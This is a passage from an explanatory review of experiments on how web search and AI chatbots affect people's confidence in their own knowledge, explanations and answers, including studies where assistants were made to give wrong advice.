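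Flanagin and Lew came closer to separating the two. They gave all participants the same 15 trivia questions, then asked them to predict their percentage score on a similar quiz without a search engine. In the first study, with 178 people, one group searched at once, a second had to think for six seconds before searching, and a third wrote down all their answers before searching for any. In the second study, with 266 people, everyone wrote down answers first. Then some searched, some were given the correct answers, and the rest did neither.

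| Study and group | Average forecast of unaided score |
|---|---|
| 1: searched at once | 73% |
| 1: thought for six seconds, then searched | 73% |
| 1: answered, then searched | 62% |
| 2: answered, then searched | 67% |
| 2: answered, then received the answers | 65% |
| 2: answered only | 64% |

Having to commit to an answer lowered the forecast by about 11 points, or half a standard deviation. Merely pausing to think did not lower it. And once people had committed themselves, searching made no reliable difference: the three groups in the second study are within about three points of each other, which is well within chance. (The group that answered and then searched appears in both studies, with forecasts of 62% and 67%, so comparisons between the studies are only good to about five points.)

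This fits the idea of a missing correction at least as well as the idea that Google adds something. It is also useful in practice, since writing down an answer first takes little effort. But Flanagin and Lew did not give their participants the second quiz, so we can't tell from these studies which forecasts were more accurate.

In Ward's last experiment, participants had to recall the past instead of predicting the future. They answered 50 questions using either Google or Wikipedia. They later saw those questions again, mixed with 20 new ones, and had to say whether they had answered each from their own knowledge or from the internet. According to PsyPost's *People attribute information they found online to their own memory*, the Google group made more mistakes about the source, and more often credited their own memory with answers they had found online. This result is harder to explain by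 a missing correction, because both groups had looked things up and so had the same opportunity to discover their ignorance. The difference must come from how the answers reached them. The Google group was confusing memory with the internet in the strict sense, although the comparison with Wikipedia can't show how common this confusion is.

Overestimation can also grow because performance falls. Fisher, Smiley and Grillo compared people who searched for information with people who received it directly, and then tested both. The searchers learned less but were at least as confident. If the boiler owner expects to answer seven questions out of ten after reading a leaflet and gets six right, they overestimate by one. If they expect seven after searching and get four, they overestimate by three, even though they are no more confident. Flanagin and Lew report the proposed explanation that people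 who think they already know something make less effort to memorize it.

### Contrary results

In an experiment by Amanda Ferguson, David McLean and Evan Risko (2015), internet access made people less willing to say they knew something. About 100 people answered general-knowledge questions, such as the capital of France, or said they didn't know. For half of the study, anyone who said they didn't know had to look up the answer. The University of Waterloo's *Access to the Internet makes us less willing to say we know things* reports that people were about 5% more likely to say "don't know" when they had internet access, and that in some contexts they also felt they knew less.

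The first of these results need not conflict with Ward's. Without the internet, someone who is 60% sure of a capital city can only guess or go without an answer. With it, they can say "don't know" and get the right answer a few seconds later, so they can be choosier about when to rely on their memory without changing their opinion of it. Risko similarly suggests in *Access to the Internet influences our willingness to answer questions* that finding out is rewarding, which may make people less keen to offer an answer that could be wrong. Fraundorf and colleagues also interpret the result as people withholding an answer until they can consult a source. The lower feeling of knowing is harder to reconcile with the view that access always inflates self-judgment. A difference in the order of steps may explain it, since Ferguson's participants had to decide whether they knew the answer before they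 could search, much as in the condition where Flanagin and Lew got their lowest forecasts.

A 2021 experiment by Stephanie Pieschl challenges Fisher, Goddu and Keil more directly. She randomly gave or denied 184 people internet access in a first phase, and did so again in a second phase with unrelated questions. In the second phase, people also wrote out some of their explanations. Those with internet access wrote better answers and overestimated their quality by more, even when they judged them after writing. But internet use in the first phase did not raise self-judgments on the unrelated questions in the second; such a rise would have been the distinctive sign of mistaking access for knowledge. The experiment would very probably have detected an effect of 0.5 standard deviations but had only about an even chance of detecting one of 0.3, so a modest effect remains possible.

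Pieschl did find that people overestimated how well they performed with the help of a browser, but the effect was smaller in the next attempt. Mattes and Pieschl (2022), in *An Alignment of Standards Enhances Metacognitive Judgment Accuracy in Explanatory Knowledge Tasks*, had 166 people write explanations with and without the internet, with 15 minutes for each. Two raters graded the answers without knowing which had been written with the internet. Before writing, people overestimated their answers by 0.60 points with the internet and by 0.25 without it. After writing, the figures were 0.55 and 0.25. The differences between the two conditions were 0.19 and 0.16 standard deviations, compared with 0.55 in the original experiment. Mattes and Pieschl count this as a replication, but they tested only for a difference in the predicted direction, and neither result would have been significant at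 the usual threshold in an ordinary two-sided test.

Mattes and Pieschl also questioned whether the overestimate showed overconfidence. The researchers had calculated it by subtracting a grade (0 to 7) from participants' confidence that they had given "a good answer" (1 to 7). Someone who thinks a good answer to "How does the heart pump blood?" is one that would satisfy a child will look overconfident if the grader expects a description of every valve. Mattes and Pieschl showed participants the grading scheme and had them write two more explanations. The answers were no better, but the self-ratings fell, and for explanations written with the internet they now matched the grades.

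The grading scheme always came after two rounds of explaining in this comparison, so the drop could have been the effect Meyers and colleagues observed, in which explaining one thing lowers people's ratings of other things. But in one of their two samples, Mattes and Pieschl also compared different people with and without the scheme, and got similar results. A good part of the overestimation in experiments like these therefore seems to be a disagreement about what counts as a good explanation.

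Factual questions leave less room for such disagreement, but the problem remains. Mattes and Pieschl cite work by Dunn and colleagues (2021), who found that people judged their answers to general-knowledge questions less accurately with the internet than without it. The paper's title also reports deficits in "metacognitive sensitivity", another name for discrimination.

Some apparent support for the illusion is also weak because it comes from a questionnaire on "cognitive self-esteem" that covers finding information as well as thinking and remembering. Ward, Akgun and Toker, and several others use it. One item is "I know where to look to answer questions I don't know myself". People with a search engine are right to agree more strongly with that, so their higher ratings on it aren't evidence of an illusion. Akgun and Toker found that 164 students rated themselves higher with search access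 than without it. The students who started lowest rose most, but regression to the mean alone would produce that pattern. The memory items are better evidence. In Flanagin and Lew's second study, people who searched after answering rated their memory at 3.70 out of 5, against 3.36 for those who only answered, although the two groups' forecasts for the next quiz hardly differed.

A higher opinion of oneself can even be more accurate. In a third study with 472 people, Flanagin and Lew asked participants to estimate their rank on a quiz they had taken before any searching. The best performers usually underestimated their rank, and access to the answers on the web removed that tendency.

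### What people think the question means

The question "How well could you explain how tornadoes form?" leaves unclear whether you may look up the answer. People who have just spent ten minutes searching for explanations online could reasonably assume they may, and rate how well they could explain it with the browser open, while people who have spent ten minutes without the internet would assume they may not. The searchers would then give higher ratings without either group being mistaken.

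When asked directly, people report thinking this way to some extent. Flanagin and Lew's questionnaire included five statements about the web as a partner, such as that having information online "is like knowing something myself". Average agreement was 3.19 on a scale from 1 to 5, slightly above neutral. Sloman and Rabb's results with glowing rocks can be read the same way. If "I understand it" sometimes means "people like us understand it", then the claim becomes false when the explanation is secret, and the participants were using "understand" consistently.

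Fisher, Goddu and Keil anticipated the objection. In one experiment they replaced the rating with brain scans showing different amounts of activity, and asked participants which image would look most like their own brain while they answered questions on the new topics. Searchers chose images showing more activity. This measure refers only to the participant's own brain, but it doesn't fully answer the objection, because someone who imagines giving a full explanation, with or without notes, will presumably imagine an active brain.

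Ward's forecasts are better evidence because the question ruled out Google. Flanagin and Lew also told people to imagine a quiz without a search engine, and those who had searched straight away still expected to get 73% of it right. Participants could have overlooked the instruction, but anyone who read it and still answered as though they had a search engine came very close to mistaking access to information for knowledge, the error that the ambiguity was supposed to explain away. The confusion over sources in Ward's last experiment does not depend on the wording of a hypothetical question.

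The ambiguity probably accounts for some of the difference in the experiments that asked only about "ability to explain", including Eliseev and Marsh's, but nobody has measured how much. An experimenter could measure it by asking half of the searchers how well they could explain tornadoes with the internet and the other half how well they could explain them without it, then testing everyone under the conditions they were asked about. If the error is real, searchers asked about explaining without the internet will overestimate their performance by more than people who never searched. Experiments with chatbots need the same precaution, because participants often rate their understanding with the conversation still open.

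## Judging one's own explanation after asking a chatbot

Following an explanation is easier than producing one. *Cognitive offloading and metacognitive calibration in generative AI-mediated doctoral learning*, an interview study, describes a philosophy student who thought they had understood a concept because the AI system's paragraph about it was so fluent. They later found they could repeat its wording but not rebuild the argument. Interviews like this show that the mistake happens, but not how often, or whether a good textbook would have misled the student as much. To find that out, researchers have to vary how people get an explanation, and compare how well people think they can explain the subject with the explanations they then write.

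### The same text from a chatbot and on a page

*Overconfidence without Understanding*, a preprint, reports an experiment of this kind with 102 university students and four questions. *Fulfilling Curiosity with AI*, a conference poster by Aslanov and Felmer (2025), appears to describe the same experiment in more detail. Before the experiment, the researchers had ChatGPT write a detailed answer to each question, such as how zippers work. One group of students put the questions to a custom version of ChatGPT, which returned the prepared answers. A second group read the same answers on a screen without knowing where they came from, and a third group got nothing to read. All the students rated how good an explanation they could give on a seven-point scale, then wrote the explanation and rated it.

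The students who had used the chatbot lowered their ratings the most, by 0.54 points more than students who had read the same answers on a page and 0.90 points more than students who had read nothing. The chatbot users also wrote shorter explanations than the page readers, and coders found their explanations less accurate.

This comparison is informative because the groups read identical texts. Normally, an assistant's answer about zippers would differ from an encyclopedia's entry. If the answer were clearer, its reader might understand zippers better and be right to feel more confident. Here, the quality of the text cannot explain the chatbot users' larger drop or their poorer explanations.

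The two groups still differed in more than asking a question, because only the chatbot users knew they were reading ChatGPT's answers. People who trust ChatGPT, or who are used to asking it again whenever they forget something, may read its answers less carefully. An experimenter could separate the effect of asking from the effect of knowing the source by adding a group that reads the same texts on a page labeled "written by ChatGPT".

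It is also unclear whether the chatbot made anyone think more highly of themselves. The chatbot users wrote worse explanations, so their ratings may have fallen further simply because they had more to correct. Similarly, the web searchers studied by Fisher, Smiley and Grillo learned less but stayed just as confident.

The sample was small. If the groups were equal in size, each had 34 students, enough for a good chance of detecting a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations but not one of 0.3. Aslanov and Felmer estimate an extra drop of 0.54 points, but given their standard error, the true figure could plausibly be anything from almost zero to a full point. Small studies that find a clear difference also tend to exaggerate it, because smaller differences would not have stood out from the noise. With only four questions, one or two unusual ones could also have strongly affected the result.

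The figures also imply that the drop was about 0.36 points larger after reading the text on a page than after reading nothing, a difference that could be due to chance. So the experiment gives some evidence that asking a chatbot widens the gap between how well people expect to explain something and how well they think they did, but it doesn't establish that reading an explanation on a page does.

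### Comparing assistants with web search

A much larger set of experiments seems to support the opposite conclusion. *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (Melumad and Yun, 2025) reports seven experiments with 10,462 people in total. In most of them, people used either an assistant or a web search to learn about a practical topic, such as how to plant a vegetable garden, and then wrote advice to a friend.

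Melumad reports in *Learning With AI Falls Short Compared to Old-Fashioned Web Search* that the assistant users felt they had learned less. They also wrote shorter, more generic advice with fewer facts. Readers who did not know how the writers had learned about the topic found the assistant users' advice less helpful and were less likely to follow it.

Melumad and Yun also tried to rule out that Google had simply shown people more varied information. Hedrih (2026), in *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search*, describes an experiment in which 1,979 people were limited to one query and received the same facts, either as a series of linked websites or as a ChatGPT-style summary. In another experiment, everyone used Google, but some people saw ordinary results and others saw Google's AI Overview summary. The summaries led to thinner advice in both experiments.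 Adding live web links to an assistant's answers did not eliminate the difference, because people who had a summary felt little need to read the sources.

The advice participants wrote is an imperfect measure of what they knew. Assistant users put less thought and time into writing it, and Hedrih notes that participants' pay did not depend on its quality. Some may have known more about growing vegetables than they bothered to write down.

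Even if the advice reflects their knowledge, people who think they have learned less do not necessarily overestimate their understanding less. Suppose people who searched the web rate their understanding at 6 out of 7 and a grader gives them a 5, while people who used an assistant rate theirs at 5 and get a 3. The assistant users rate themselves lower but overestimate their understanding by two points, compared with one point for the searchers. To compare overestimation between the groups, Melumad and Yun would have needed to collect self-ratings and grades on the same scale. Their results do count against the simpler idea that people who use an assistant always feel they have learned more.

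### Why the two results may both be right

In both studies, assistant users wrote worse texts than the comparison group. The findings on how people judged themselves seem to conflict, but the studies used different comparison groups and asked participants different questions at different times.

Aslanov and Felmer compared asking a chatbot with reading a page, while Melumad and Yun compared it with searching the web, which also raises people's ratings of how well they can explain things. If, hypothetically, people rated themselves 4 on average after reading a page, 4.5 after asking an assistant, and 5 after searching the web, the assistant would raise self-ratings compared with reading but lower them compared with searching. An experiment with all three groups could test whether ratings follow this order.

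The timing of the ratings may matter even more. Aslanov and Felmer's students first rated themselves before they wrote anything. Melumad and Yun had people write their advice first and then asked how much they had learned, according to Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy*. Someone who had just struggled to write a paragraph about vegetable gardens had reason to think they had learned little. The chatbot users in the smaller experiment also lowered their ratings after writing, and by more than anyone else. Melumad and Yun's chatbot users could therefore have been just as overconfident when they stopped using the chatbot, and become more modest while writing. Asking half of the participants before they write and the other half afterwards would test this.

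The wording also differs, since "How good an explanation could you give?" asks people for a forecast and "How much did you learn?" asks them about a change in their knowledge. People may answer the second question partly by recalling how long they spent and how many sources they opened, and web searchers spent longer and opened more. Our boiler owner could read one clear summary, feel able to explain heat pumps to anyone, and still say they had learned only two or three new things.

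The topics also differed. Melumad and Yun used planting vegetables, which is a procedure. Rozenblit and Keil found no illusion for procedures, so people may already judge their own understanding of this topic fairly accurately.

Of these differences, timing has the most direct support, because in one of the two studies self-ratings fell as people wrote. Timing could be the whole explanation only if web searchers' ratings fall less when they write, which is plausible because they had more to say.

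### When a higher self-rating is justified

People who feel they understand more after reading an AI explanation may be right. *Large Language Model–Based Simplification of Digital Therapeutics Explanations* (Seo, Yook and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 500 people each. Participants read about software that treats insomnia or nicotine dependence. Half read the manufacturer's text, and half read a version that a language model had simplified and doctors had checked.

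Readers of the simplified insomnia text raised their self-rated understanding from 1.29 to 1.61 on a scale from 0 to 4, while readers of the original went from 1.34 to 1.38. The nicotine experiment gave a similar result. But Seo and colleagues did not test what readers had understood, so the extra rise could be real learning, an illusion or both.

There is evidence that AI rewriting can improve understanding of medical texts. *Comprehension of an artificial intelligence-generated discharge letter versus a traditional discharge letter* compared two versions of the letter a patient takes home from hospital and tested readers on the diagnosis, treatment and follow-up. Among 341 adults recruited online, the median score was 4 for readers of a version by GPT-4 and 2 for readers of the ordinary letter. Among 791 medical and nursing students, the medians were 4 and 3. The researchers assigned people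 by whether their age was odd or even, which is not strictly random but is unlikely to have produced such a large difference.

Readers' ratings of a summary do not always match how well they understand it. *ReLay* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Guo and colleagues, whose readers rated AI-written and human-written summaries of health research similarly but understood the AI-written ones less well. In the *ReLay* experiment, 50 people read expert-written summaries of three studies. For three other studies, they asked a chatbot at least three questions and then read a summary personalized using that conversation. They scored higher on comprehension questions about the personalized summaries and also rated those summaries more highly.

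Here, talking to an assistant went along with better understanding as well as a better impression. But the expert summaries always came first, so practice may have helped, and 33 of the 83 people who completed the first stage left before the end. Readers also rated the summaries rather than their own understanding, and someone can rate a text as clear while knowing that they haven't grasped it.

In *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides (2026) measured both self-rated and actual understanding. They found that people who used an ordinary assistant rated their understanding highly but learned the least of any group across the designs compared.

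How people behave during the conversation may affect whether their knowledge grows as much as their confidence. In *Learning Through Dialogue*, Furniturewala, Yeo and Jaidka (2026) analysed 397 conversations between 152 people and a chatbot about political issues such as crime and unemployment. The developers had instructed the chatbot to guide people through the evidence without giving them the answers. Before and after each conversation, participants answered questions about the issue and rated their confidence in their understanding of it.

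People's confidence rose more when explanation made up a larger share of what the chatbot said. Signs of insight in what people wrote accounted for only part of this link. The link between explanation and knowledge was fully accounted for by how actively people engaged, which the researchers measured by counting words that express reasoning, doubt or certainty. This suggests that explanations can raise people's confidence even when they don't work with them enough to gain knowledge.

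That conclusion is tentative because the amounts of explanation and engagement were not randomly assigned. People who were already keen to learn may have written more thoughtfully and remembered more. The study could also have missed a weak direct link between explanation and knowledge. Still, the result suggests a limit to the experiment with identical texts. Its chatbot could only return prepared answers, so students had little chance to learn by asking why a zipper's slider has to be wedge-shaped, or by having the assistant correct their own explanations of it.

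### Understanding the topic and understanding the AI system

People sometimes ask an AI system to explain itself. The boiler owner might ask an assistant how heat pumps work, and then why it recommended one heat pump over another. They could learn from the first answer how heat pumps work and still be wrong about how the assistant chose which one to recommend.

Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, studied this kind of misunderstanding before ChatGPT existed. Their AI system was a program that predicted whether borrowers would fail to repay a loan. It combined the votes of 100 decision trees, which made it accurate but hard to follow. For each loan application, participants saw the predicted risk and how much each fact about the borrower had raised or lowered it. These amounts are called Shapley values, after a method in game theory for dividing up a joint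 result fairly, and they add up exactly:

Predicted risk = average risk + sum of the contributions

The average risk was 32%. For one applicant, having three or more dependents lowered this by 7 points, and the other facts raised or lowered it further. Such an explanation is correct for a single application but doesn't give the general rule, because the same fact can matter a lot for one borrower and hardly at all for another. Participants had to work out the program's overall behaviour from examples.

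Chromik and colleagues repeatedly asked participants to rate their understanding of the program on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant knowing which facts matter more than others. Forty people took part in video calls with a moderator, and 107 took part online without one. The online group also rated themselves before seeing any explanations.

| When people rated their understanding | Video call (40 people) | Online (107 people) |
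|---|---|---|
| After seeing only the predictions | not asked | 4.33 |
| After seeing the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing how the program works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After trying to predict its output | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing how many predictions were right | 3.73 | 3.64 |

Guessing on the eight-question test would give about 1.9 right answers. The video-call group averaged 2.85 and the online group 2.66, so people had learned something, but not much. While taking the test, they did not notice how little they had learned. In the online group, the average rating stayed almost the same until participants saw their results, when 67% of them lowered their ratings.

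The video-call group was the only one in which writing an explanation clearly lowered ratings. Those participants spent an average of 11 minutes writing, compared with 7 minutes for the online group. The groups were also recruited from different places (a university mailing list and a website for paid studies), so the moderator may not be the only reason for the difference. But it seems that people can miss the flaws in their explanation if they write it quickly.

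The explanations raised the online group's average by only 0.42 points. Most of the unwarranted confidence was already there after five minutes of looking at predictions without explanations. Everyone saw the explanations before the test, so we can't tell how much of that small increase was justified by better understanding.

The Shapley values were calculated from the loan program, but an assistant's reasons for its recommendation are more generated text, which may not describe what led to the recommendation. A user who understands those reasons perfectly may still not know why the assistant made it. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), a language model explained charts of how other AI systems reach their results. The added explanations raised both perceived understanding and perceived trust among 128 people. If such an explanation is wrong, people could become more confident in a mistaken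 picture of the system and also trust the system more.

The evaluation for *PatchLens* (2026), a tool that teaches non-experts how language models work, can check such confidence because it pairs self-ratings with test questions on the same knowledge. For example, it tests whether people can distinguish a model being confident from a model being correct, and separately asks how well they understand that distinction. People take the test only after using the tool, so that the questions don't give them hints. *Investigating Co-Constructive Behavior of Large Language Models in Explanation Dialogues* (2025) uses the same order for conversations with a language model about other subjects. A test given only at the end can show that people overestimate their understanding, but not that the conversation caused this. Showing the cause also requires a comparable group that learned the same material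 without an assistant.

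## Confidence in answers reached with an assistant

People often want answers from an assistant rather than explanations. Someone who asks about their boiler, for example, then has to judge how many of the answers are right, and whether they know enough to reply when a neighbour asks about a stone cottage.

### People overestimate about as much without an assistant

In the law-school-test experiment described in the first section, people using ChatGPT scored 13.0 out of 20 on average. Afterwards, they thought they had scored 16.5 and would have scored 11.6 without it. Before starting, they had expected to solve 16.0 problems with ChatGPT and 11.6 without it, according to a preprint of the same research, *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2025).

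Working through the test with ChatGPT did not raise people's opinion of what they could do alone. They overestimated their joint score, mostly because they had expected too much beforehand. Their estimates were three points too high before ChatGPT had answered anything and three and a half points too high afterwards.

Everyone in that experiment used ChatGPT, so it doesn't show whether they would have overestimated less on their own. A second experiment, with 452 people, allows that comparison. Fernandes and colleagues ran it to check whether people had misjudged their scores because they had no reason to try, so they promised a small bonus for an accurate guess. People who took the test unaided in earlier research had no such bonus, so the researchers also recruited a new group to work without ChatGPT and promised it the same bonus.

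| | With ChatGPT (245 people) | Without it (207 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Guessed score | 17.1 | 13.6 |
| Actual score | 13.3 | 9.7 |
| Overestimation | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| Confidence in right answers (0 to 100) | 86 | 78 |
| Confidence in wrong answers (0 to 100) | 83 | 73 |
| AUC | 0.62 | 0.61 |

The ChatGPT users did not overestimate their scores more than the unaided group did. The spread of individual errors suggests that the true difference could be up to about three-quarters of a question in either direction, but a difference of two or three questions is very unlikely. The two groups were also equally poor at telling their right answers from their wrong ones.

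The answer-by-answer ratings suggest that ChatGPT users were, if anything, less overconfident than the other participants. Their average confidence was roughly 85, and 67% of their answers were right. Participants without ChatGPT had an average confidence of roughly 75 and got 49% right. Confidence therefore exceeded accuracy by about 18 points for the ChatGPT users and 27 for the others. These gaps are rough because participants rated their confidence on a slider from "unsure" to "certain", not as a probability.

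Uneven exclusions weaken the comparison. Fernandes and colleagues recruited 250 people for each group, then excluded 43 from the unaided group but only 5 from the other, mostly for finishing too quickly. People who rushed may have scored badly without realising it, or may have known they were guessing, so it is hard to tell which way the exclusions shifted the result.

The first experiment seemed to show that ChatGPT makes people more overconfident. In a statistical model, the estimated upward bias was 0.45 for its participants and 0.23 for the earlier unaided sample. In the second experiment, the same model's estimates were 0.63 with ChatGPT and 0.75 without it, with no clear difference between them. Fernandes and colleagues suggest that the second experiment's smaller sample made these estimates less precise. But the second experiment is still the better guide, because the first compared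 its participants with a sample from a different study.

News coverage has left this unclear. Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* mentions that half of the participants worked without AI but does not say how they compared. Dolan (2025), in *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence*, describes both groups but omits how much the unaided group overestimated its performance. A reader of either could easily conclude that ChatGPT caused the whole four-point error.

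In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), people who had used AI and people who had not also did not differ significantly in their errors when predicting a final test score. In that experiment, however, every group guessed too low.

Some ChatGPT users overestimated their scores more than others. In both law-school-test experiments, people who rated their own technical understanding of AI more highly overestimated by more, with a correlation of about 0.2, and did not score better. Those high ratings may reflect a tendency to rate oneself highly on everything, though Aalto University presents the result as a surprising effect of AI literacy. In the first experiment, the 31 people who described ChatGPT as a partner ("we did this") guessed 18.2 and scored 13.1, while the 145 who mostly copied its answers guessed 16.8 and scored 13.0.

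People also overrated how much ChatGPT had helped them. Participants in the first experiment believed that it had added about five right answers (16.5 against 11.6), but judging by the groups in the second, it added between three and four. Software developers also misjudged how AI affected their speed in a 2025 trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. This is an easy mistake to make because developers can see how long a task took with an assistant but not how long it would have taken without one.

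### The user who always guesses 17

Suppose someone takes the 20-question test with an assistant and, without giving it any thought, guesses that they scored 17. With the 2024 model they score 13, so they have overestimated by four. A year later they take a similar test with a better model, guess 17 again and score 19, so they have underestimated by two. By this measure they have gone from overconfident to modest, even though they knew nothing about their own results either time.

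Overestimation is the difference between the score people guess and the score they get, so it changes when the score changes, even if the guess stays the same. The maximum score also limits it, so someone who scores 19 out of 20 can overestimate by at most one point.

As models improve, studies that use the same questions will probably find that users overestimate their scores less. Users benefit from being less wrong about their scores, but the smaller error is not evidence that they have become better at judging themselves, and it can grow again when they bring the assistant harder questions. For the same reason, a company can't show that a new assistant improves its users' self-knowledge just by showing that they overestimate less than they did with the old one.

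Discrimination is a better test in principle, because the person who always guesses 17 has no idea which answers are wrong under either model, but it becomes harder to measure as people get fewer answers wrong. With 19 right answers and one wrong one, the AUC depends entirely on how confident the person felt about the one wrong answer, and with 20 right answers it can't be calculated. *Designing Against Deskilling* could calculate it for only about 400 of 704 participants, because the others got everything right or everything wrong.

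Real people are a little less rigid than this imaginary user. In the law-school-test experiments, guesses and scores correlated at a little over 0.3. Changing how often the assistant is right is a more direct test of how far people's confidence follows their results.

### When the assistant is right half the time

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, used seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In a similar puzzle, a heat pump and its thermostat cost £5,100 together, and the pump costs £5,000 more than the thermostat. Many people first think the thermostat costs £100, but it costs £50.

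In their first experiment, 121 people solved the puzzles alone and 238 could consult ChatGPT. Hidden instructions made ChatGPT randomly give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short justification. People with access consulted it on about half the puzzles.

| | Share of puzzles solved | Overall confidence |
|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 45.8% | 65.3 |
| Assistant, on puzzles where it was right | 71.0% | |
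| Assistant, on puzzles where it was wrong | 31.5% | |
| Assistant, all puzzles | about 51% | 77.0 |

Access to the assistant raised confidence by 12 points but the share of puzzles solved by only about 5. If we treat the confidence rating as an estimate of the share of right answers, which is questionable, people with the assistant overestimated their scores by about 26 points and people without it by about 20.

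Participants' confidence also hardly changed with the number of puzzles the assistant got wrong for them, which makes them fairly close to the user who always guesses 17. Each extra puzzle it got wrong should have lowered a person's total by five to six percentage points (the 39.5-point gap in the table, spread over seven puzzles). Their confidence fell by 1.1 points, which could be due to chance, and the data make a fall of more than about three points unlikely.

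The figures also let us work out roughly what would happen with a better assistant. If it is right on a share a of the puzzles, and people consult and believe it as often as they did here, then

Share of puzzles solved = 31.5% + 39.5% × a

An assistant that is right more than 36% of the time would raise scores above the 45.8% that people achieved alone. If confidence stayed at 77, users would overestimate their scores less than unaided people do once the assistant was right more than about two-thirds of the time, and by only 6 points if it was always right. So this experiment and the one by Fernandes and colleagues need not conflict, because an assistant can raise people's confidence by a fairly constant amount, and whether that is too much depends on how much it improves their answers.

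Shaw and Nave observed people adopting an AI system's output with minimal scrutiny, which they call "cognitive surrender". They distinguish it from offloading, in which someone hands a well-defined part of a task to a tool, such as a calculator, and keeps thinking about the rest. They found that people who consulted the assistant followed its advice 93% of the time when it was right and 80% of the time when it was wrong.

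The second figure overstates how much people stopped thinking for themselves. The assistant's wrong answer was always the tempting one, so someone who had already decided that the thermostat costs £100, and then saw the assistant agree, counts as having followed bad advice. Most unaided answers were wrong too. The fall from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm because it compares people who received bad advice with people who received none. Even by that measure, the assistant led a good number of people to abandon the right answer or stop looking for it.

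Surrender can also be reduced. In a further experiment with 450 people, Shaw and Nave paid some participants for each right answer and told them after every puzzle whether they had solved it. Those participants rejected wrong advice 42% of the time, compared with 20% in the group without payment or feedback, and were slightly more likely to accept right advice. Since payment and feedback came together, we can't tell how much each contributed. People were about equally confident in individual answers whether the assistant had been right or wrong. Their confidence was still somewhat related to their own accuracy, as a rating 10 points higher went with 22% better odds of being correct.

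### Deciding whether to answer at all

When the neighbour asks about the cottage, the boiler owner can say "I don't know". Koriat and Goldsmith, whose experiments with blank answers appear in the first section, proposed in 1996 that people decide whether to answer in two steps. They find their best answer and judge how likely it is to be right. Then they give it if their confidence passes a threshold, which they raise or lower depending on the reward for a right answer and the penalty for a wrong one.

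For someone who only wants to maximise their winnings, the threshold is easy to calculate. Suppose a right answer earns G, a wrong answer costs L and a blank earns nothing. With a chance p of being right, answering earns pG − (1 − p)L on average, which is more than nothing when

p > L / (G + L)

If the reward for a right answer equals the penalty for a wrong one, it makes sense to answer whenever one is more than 50% sure. If the penalty is nine times the reward, one should be at least 90% sure. If there is no penalty, it makes sense to answer everything.

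An assistant can change the decision by making people more confident in their best answer or by lowering the confidence they accept as good enough.

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments with 3,132 people to test how access to an assistant affects whether people say they don't know. They asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They chose details that people rarely write about online so that the language model, Step 3.5 Flash, would make something up, and it was almost always wrong. Participants could leave any question blank or write that they didn't know, and even a hesitant guess ("green?") counted as an answer.

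In the first experiment, people declined to answer 36% of the questions when they had no assistant and 6% when they could consult one. The model had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so Marcoccia and colleagues repeated the experiment with stored copies of its wrong answers. This time people declined to answer 44% of the questions without the assistant and 3% with it.

The third experiment also asked people how confident they were, on a scale from 0 to 100. Without the assistant, average confidence was 30 and 28% of answers were correct, so confidence roughly matched accuracy overall. With the assistant, average confidence was 76 and 10% of answers were correct. Neither Fernandes and colleagues nor Shaw and Nave found a gap nearly that large, probably because the assistants in their experiments were right much more often.

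In the last three experiments, some participants also earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for a blank.

| Experiment and payment | "Don't know" without / with assistant | Correct without / with assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 3, unpaid | 17% / 1% | 28% / 10% |
| 3, paid | 21% / 2% | 33% / 17% |
| 4, unpaid | 32% / 2% | 28% / 11% |
| 4, paid | 41% / 8% | 27% / 16% |
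| 5, unpaid | 35% / 1% | 27% / 7% |
| 5, paid | 39% / 7% | 27% / 14% |

The shares of correct answers are out of all six questions, so wrong guesses on questions that people would otherwise have left blank can't have lowered them. People must have given up correct answers that they knew, or would have reached, in favour of what the assistant told them.

Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that having a fluent answer available lowers the threshold at which people decide they know enough. Their results fit a simpler account just as well, in which the threshold stayed the same and people became more confident. In the paid version of the third experiment, a participant had to be 50% sure for an answer to be worth giving. Average confidence was 38 without the assistant and 74 with it, so most people who believed their own ratings would have answered far more often with the assistant even with the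 same threshold. Comparing questions on which people with and without the assistant reported the same confidence would separate the two accounts. If the threshold dropped, people with the assistant should still leave fewer of those questions blank.

If assistants inflate confidence, the remedy is to give people better information about how likely an answer is to be right. This might not be enough if assistants instead lower the threshold for answering, because people could then answer too readily even when they know the odds.

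### What payment changed

Payment led people with an assistant to give more correct answers. The advice was the same whether or not they were paid, so paid participants must have relied on it less. In the fourth experiment, which showed a reminder of the payment rule with every question, paid participants consulted the assistant on 4.5 of the six questions and unpaid participants on 5.3. In the fifth, the advice appeared on the screen automatically, and payment still doubled the share of correct answers, from 7% to 14%, so some people had evidently read the advice and rejected it.

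Payment did much less to restore "I don't know" answers. In the fourth experiment, it raised their share by 9 percentage points without the assistant and by 6 with it. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that payment would have less effect when an assistant was available, but none of the three experiments showed a significantly smaller effect.

Under the payment rule, people with the assistant lost an average of 36 to 39 cents over the six questions, and people without it lost 3 to 8 cents. The unaided group lost money because they answered a little too often. Between 42% and 46% of the answers they chose to give were right, and they needed 50% to break even. These sums are small, and people might be more careful when a mistake could ruin their heating system.

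### What deliberately wrong advice can show

In everyday use, it is hard to tell whether someone who relies on an assistant is being careless, because the assistant is usually right and relying on it is sensible. Experiments can avoid this difficulty by making the assistant's advice wrong. If people still answer and their scores fall, the assistant has led them to answer questions they would have done better to skip.

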